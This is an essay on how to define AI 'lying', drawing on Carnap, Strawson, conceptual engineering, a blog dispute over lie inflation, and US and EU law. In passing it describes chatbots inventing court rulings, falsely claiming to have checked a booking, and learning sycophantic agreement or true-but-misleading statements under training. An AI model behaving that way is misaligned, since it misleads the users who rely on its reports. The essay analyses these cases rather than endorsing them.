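A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 20% confirms the diagnosis in the sense of making it more likely, but not in the sense of putting its probability above a threshold of 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who mix the two senses can end up with a proof that every statement confirms every other.

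Using two definitions of AI lying could cause similar trouble. Suppose a consumer group counts a chatbot's statement as a lie if it is false and customers believe it, and reports that the chatbot lies in 5% of conversations. A journalist who assumes that liars know the truth will conclude that the chatbot knew the truth in all of those conversations. Both definitions may be sensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from either. The group and the journalist could avoid the problem by saying which definition they mean.

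### Does a new definition change the subject?

In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that explication cannot solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts, because it changes the subject. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder thinks critics have made this objection sound cruder than it was. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, and neither seems to be wrong. One might conclude, oddly, that the plate is neither warm nor cold. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer shows who is mistaken. But we still don't know why the reasoning about warmth seemed convincing. For Strawson, solving the problem includes explaining what misled us.

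A lawyer who has relied on a court ruling invented by a chatbot may face a similar puzzle. The chatbot seems to have lied, because it told her with great confidence something no honest colleague would have said. But it also seems that nobody involved knew the ruling was invented, and it sounds impossible for there to be a lie when nobody knows better. An engineer might tell her that the statement wasn't a lie by the laboratory's definition, because the model did not represent it as false. That answers the engineer's question, but the lawyer still doesn't know whether she was wrong to feel lied to, or why.

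Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things, but that scientists sometimes need a microtome, which cuts very thin slices. Patrick Maher, whom Pinder quotes, points out that nobody accuses a bacteriologist of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife because the bacteriologist had no question about pocketknives. But someone who wants to understand an everyday concept does have a question about everyday language. The comparison therefore works for engineers who want to test a detector, but not for the lawyer.

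Carnap also replied that many traditional problems were products of vague language and deserved to disappear. That may be true of some puzzles about machine minds, but it would not help the lawyer, who still has to decide whether to complain about dishonesty or about a defective product.

#### Learning about the old concept from the new one

Pinder's most useful distinction is between introducing a new concept and giving up the old one. A physicist can use the scientific concept of temperature at work and still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Strawson's complaint about scientific concepts is about giving up the old ones. Researchers who define "lie" for a benchmark can still use the word in its ordinary sense elsewhere.

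Keeping both concepts also lets us reason from one to the other. Maher suggests that if something is true of the exact concept, and the two concepts agree in most other cases, it is probably true of the everyday concept too. A laboratory might find that a model often lies in the technical sense and infer that it often lies in the ordinary sense. As Pinder notes, Strawson could answer that such an inference depends on an accurate description of how the everyday concept works. For lying, much of that description would have to come from the experiments on ordinary speakers, and most of the description for lying by machines doesn't exist yet.

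#### Replies from conceptual engineering

Philosophers now often discuss explication as part of conceptual engineering, the attempt to assess and improve concepts. In their introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), Herman Cappelen and David Plunkett accept that some revisions go too far. Someone who replaces the concept of a cow with the concept of a fox has changed the subject rather than improved the concept.

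Cappelen's own answer to Strawson is that a topic can survive a change in what a word means. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that this answer works if Strawson's objection rests on ordinary judgments about whether people are still discussing the same thing, but not if it rests on theoretical grounds. If ordinary judgments decide whether the topic has changed, researchers cannot ignore them and need to know whether the public would count a laboratory's "lies" as lies. They could show people examples the laboratory had labelled and ask whether the researchers were talking about lying or about something else.

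Other philosophers, including Sally Haslanger and Amie Thomasson, hold that revising a concept doesn't change the subject as long as the concept keeps its function. A definition of AI lying would then still be about lying if it helped people do what they use the word "lie" to do. This is plausible, but it replaces the original disagreement with one about what the function is.

Belleri (2021) finds both replies inadequate and suggests distinguishing two kinds of inquiry. In a "semantically conservative" inquiry, people agree at the outset not to change what their words mean, while in a "semantically progressive" one they allow such changes. On this view, changing the subject is a fault only in a conservative inquiry. A newspaper that asks whether chatbots lie is presumably conducting a conservative inquiry, since its readers expect "lie" to have its usual meaning. A team designing a benchmark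 can choose a progressive one, provided that it doesn't report its results to the public as though the meaning had stayed the same.

### Is "lie" just a tool for blaming and trusting?

A more radical objection to step 6 is that "lie" is a practical concept, which exists to guide conduct and not to describe anything a scientist could study. When an accountant says that Tom lied about an invoice, her colleagues learn that they should blame Tom, not just correct him, and check what he says next. People need such a word even if all that liars share is that others have reason to treat them this way.

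The word "weed" seems to work like this. Plants in a flower bed are weeds because gardeners don't want them there. Gardeners largely agree about which plants those are, but a botanist who dissected them would find nothing that only weeds share. On this view, the 92% who said that Kneer's robot lied were deciding how to treat it, and an engineer who looks for lying inside a machine would fail for the same reason as the botanist, even if everyone agreed that the machine lied. Nobody seems to have published the objection in quite this form, although Willison comes close when he advises people to say that ChatGPT lies, on the grounds that the warning works.

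Some of the evidence fits the objection. Participants were less likely to say that a teacher who knowingly said something false had lied if he meant well. Participants also blamed Ken less, and were less likely to accuse him of lying, when his statement turned out to be true. But students were no more likely to accuse a senator of lying if the senator was from the other side of politics than if the senator was from their own.

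The comparison with weeds also fails because people use the word "lie" to decide whom to trust. A warning that Tom lies is useful only if it helps people predict which of his statements will be false. Better records would prevent a mistake about an invoice, but not a lie about it. So the word has to track some real difference between speakers, or people who relied on it would keep trusting the wrong ones. Engineers can reasonably try to measure that difference, whatever else the word is for.

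#### Why the social response matters

Kneer would probably accept that his results are partly about how people respond to robots, since he thinks those responses are what matter in practice. A hotel that installs a robot receptionist needs to know whether guests will feel cheated by it. Lay judgments are important for that reason, but that doesn't make them evidence about what is going on inside the robot.

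N. G. Laskowski gives human responses a more central place. According to MINT, a research group he is affiliated with, his chapter "Honest AI" argues that chatbots should be honest and not merely truthful, and builds a theory of AI honesty around vindicating human expectations. According to the University of Maryland's summary of "Honesty and Bad Faith" (2026), Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard describe acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow". They conclude that dishonesty doesn't require lying, because a speaker can also be dishonest by bullshitting, that is, by not caring whether what he says is true.

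Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot to check her booking. The chatbot doesn't look, but replies that the booking is fine. The reply happens to be true, and the chatbot may have no belief about the booking either way, but the traveller relied on it to look. An account based on expectations can explain what went wrong more easily than a definition of lying can.

If honesty depends on expectations, surveys become more relevant, but Kneer's question is no longer the best one to ask. Researchers would need to find out what people expect when a chatbot cites a case or says it has checked something, and then decide which expectations count. If users get used to chatbots that invent references, a chatbot that invents one has met their expectations, but it would be absurd to call it honest for that reason. Laskowski draws on the ideal observer tradition in ethics, which appeals to how someone fully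 informed and impartial would judge. That approach might exclude expectations that people have lowered only because of bad experience, but it would also mean that a survey of actual users couldn't settle the matter by itself.

### Do the consequences of a wide definition count against it?

In 2019 two bloggers disagreed about how broadly to use the word "lie" and what kind of reason could settle the question. Their dispute was about people, but most of it also applies to machines.

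In "Against Lie Inflation", a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander responded to someone who used "lie" for the honest but biased predictions of a technology entrepreneur caught up in hype. He argued that everyone is biased to some degree, so this use could make everyone a liar, and the accusation would then carry no information. He also expected that people would be angrier with each other, and that bad actors could prove almost anyone a liar and then exploit the word's old associations. Real liars would benefit most, he thought, because calling them liars would no longer alarm anybody.

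Zack Davis agreed that a useful category has to exclude something, but objected to the rest of the argument. He wrote that a man's deceptive statements don't become less deceptive because he would be angry to hear them called that. Davis also thought switching between definitions was dangerous in both directions, since a wide definition can help someone accuse the innocent and a narrow one can help the guilty pass off their lies as lesser faults. His example was a company whose staff told clients that a product already had a feature it lacked, and apparently never thought of this as lying.

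Alexander answered that appealing to consequences is a mistake when settling facts, but not when making decisions. If a programming language crashes whenever someone forgets a semicolon, that is a good reason to design it differently. He thought that where to draw a word's boundaries was partly a matter of design too. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis later drew a finer distinction between valuing how well a model of the world performs on the data one cares about and valuing features of the model itself. A doctor may reasonably prefer a classification of tumours because it predicts which patients will recover, but not because it puts a friend's tumour in a category with a nicer name.

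This distinction classifies Alexander's reasons fairly well. Loss of information is a legitimate objection to any definition, while the anger of the accused is a reason to be tactful. The reason about bad actors is harder to classify. If people predictably misunderstand a word, it works poorly for communication, and that is a fault in how the word performs, even though the harm comes from how other people understand it.

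For AI, the widest definition would count every false statement by a chatbot as a lie. Information theory gives a measure of what this would cost. If a label applies to a share p of cases, learning whether it applies gives on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten of a chatbot's false statements contradicts what the system itself represents as true. A label reserved for these gives about 0.47 bits about each false statement. A label that covers all false statements gives none, because p is 1 and anyone who knows that the statement is false already knows that the label applies. The measure doesn't show that the narrower label is about anything important. But it probably is, since the one statement in ten needs a different remedy from the other nine.

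Some wide definitions avoid this problem. Davis's *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* treats deception as a signal that systematically leads receivers to wrong predictions because misleading them is rewarded. By "rewarded" he means only that what gets rewarded happens more often, so the account doesn't require a conscious mind. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) similarly uses "lies", in quotation marks, for AI falsehoods that are actively selected for. In this sense, a chatbot that has learned to agree with its users because they rate agreement highly could be a liar, but one that was merely trained on an inaccurate encyclopedia would not be.

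Alexander eventually based much of his case on ordinary usage, arguing that a definition most people don't share invites honest confusion and deliberate abuse. One critic replied that ordinary language preserves popular mistakes, but accepted that ordinary usage matters in some contexts, such as news articles. If it matters only in some contexts, step 6 needs a qualification about who is speaking to whom.

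### How much weight, and for what purpose?

Cappelen and Plunkett note that many proposals in conceptual engineering specify who should use one concept instead of another, in what circumstances, and for what purpose. Step 6 doesn't mention people or purposes. Once someone specifies them, Step 6 is nearly right for some uses of "lie" and wrong for others.

#### Measuring models

Lay judgments should matter least when researchers only want to compare models. If a laboratory measures how often a model states what it represents as false, the measurement is the same whether the result is called "lying" or "type B error". The laboratory should still define its term clearly, and perhaps choose a less loaded word than "lying".

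Lay judgments become more relevant when researchers choose what to measure. If almost everyone thinks that Harry lied by asking whether Rosa knew that John owned a Mercedes, a benchmark made up only of statements omits something people care about. Researchers may have good reasons to leave out such questions, but they should be aware of the omission.

#### Setting training targets

The choice matters more in training, because developers reward or penalise a model according to the definition and the model adapts. Penalising statements that the model believes false could teach it to stop making them, but could also teach it to mislead people with true statements, as Brian did when he sold his car, or to avoid forming a view on anything awkward. Jessica Taylor, whose post had provoked Alexander's, raised a similar worry about people. She argued that if a community discourages only conscious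 deception, those who can conveniently forget what they know will get away with the most deception.

Developers therefore have a reason to train against more than lying, even if the narrow definition matches ordinary use perfectly. Lay judgments about what is objectionable can help them decide what else to include, because people sometimes object to things they wouldn't call lies. People also sometimes accept things they would call lies. Many participants said that a well-meaning teacher was lying when he simplified a lesson, but many parents would still want a chatbot to simplify physics for a seven-year-old.

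#### Telling the public that a model does not lie

Step 6 is closest to the truth when a company makes a promise. If it advertises that its model "does not lie", customers will understand "lie" in its ordinary sense because, as the company knows, they haven't read the definition in a technical appendix. A model might never state what it represents as false and still invent court rulings every day. The advertisement would be accurate by the company's definition, but customers who stopped checking references because of it would have a fair complaint.

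The company doesn't have to adopt the folk concept in its research. It could say instead that the model rarely contradicts its own information but often makes mistakes. That is less catchy but much harder to misunderstand. Before using the shorter claim, the company should ask a sample of customers what they take it to mean. Kneer's results can't show this, because his participants judged a single statement by a robot whose own information contradicted it, while customers have to judge a claim about millions of statements.

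#### Assigning blame

Lay judgments are good evidence about whom people will blame but poor evidence about who deserves it. Kneer reports that people readily describe artificial agents as reckless, meaning aware of a substantial risk of harm. He and Stuart found that blaming the machine can also soften people's judgments of the humans who use it. A campaign manager who has a chatbot spread rumours about a rival might therefore escape some of the blame he deserves.

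Davis's objection applies to refusing to call the chatbot a liar in order to keep people's attention on the manager. If the chatbot did lie, that remains true even if saying so helps the manager. It is better to say what the manager did as well. The word may also not affect whom people blame, because they may shift blame to a machine simply because it seems to act by itself, whatever they call its statements. Researchers could test this by describing the same campaign to two groups, telling one that the chatbot "lied" and the other that it "produced false statements", and asking both how much the manager is to blame.

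#### Law

Lawmakers often regulate the company behind a machine, which avoids the question of whether the machine can lie. In the United States, under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers that an account has no fees, the case against the bank doesn't require a theory of what the chatbot believed.

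Ordinary people matter a great deal under this standard because their understanding of the message helps determine whether it was deceptive. Lawyers sometimes use consumer surveys to establish that understanding. How people use the word "lie" doesn't matter unless the company has used it in an advertisement. In that case, a survey of what customers understood by "does not lie" could become evidence.

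The European Union's AI Act bears more closely on the dispute over intent. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. "Purposefully" suggests that the technique must have some aim, but "or the effect" means that nobody needs to have intended the distortion. The prohibition is also narrow, and would not cover a chatbot that invents a seahorse emoji. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

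Other laws do depend on a state of mind. Evans and colleagues list defamation, perjury and fraud among the laws that govern human truthfulness, and a witness generally commits perjury only by saying something she doesn't believe. The requirement varies even among fraud laws. To protect investors, New York's Martin Act lets the state bring securities cases without proving that the seller meant to deceive. So legislators have long chosen mental requirements to suit their purposes, and they can do the same for AI. Kneer thinks they may need to, and calls for work on whether norms, standards or laws should restrict deceptive robots in some areas.

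Lay judgments would matter more if a legislature banned AI systems from lying and left the word undefined. Courts often give undefined words their ordinary meaning, so a judge might have to decide whether "lie" covers a chatbot that invented a court ruling without internally representing it as false. Kneer did not test whether people would call that a lie.
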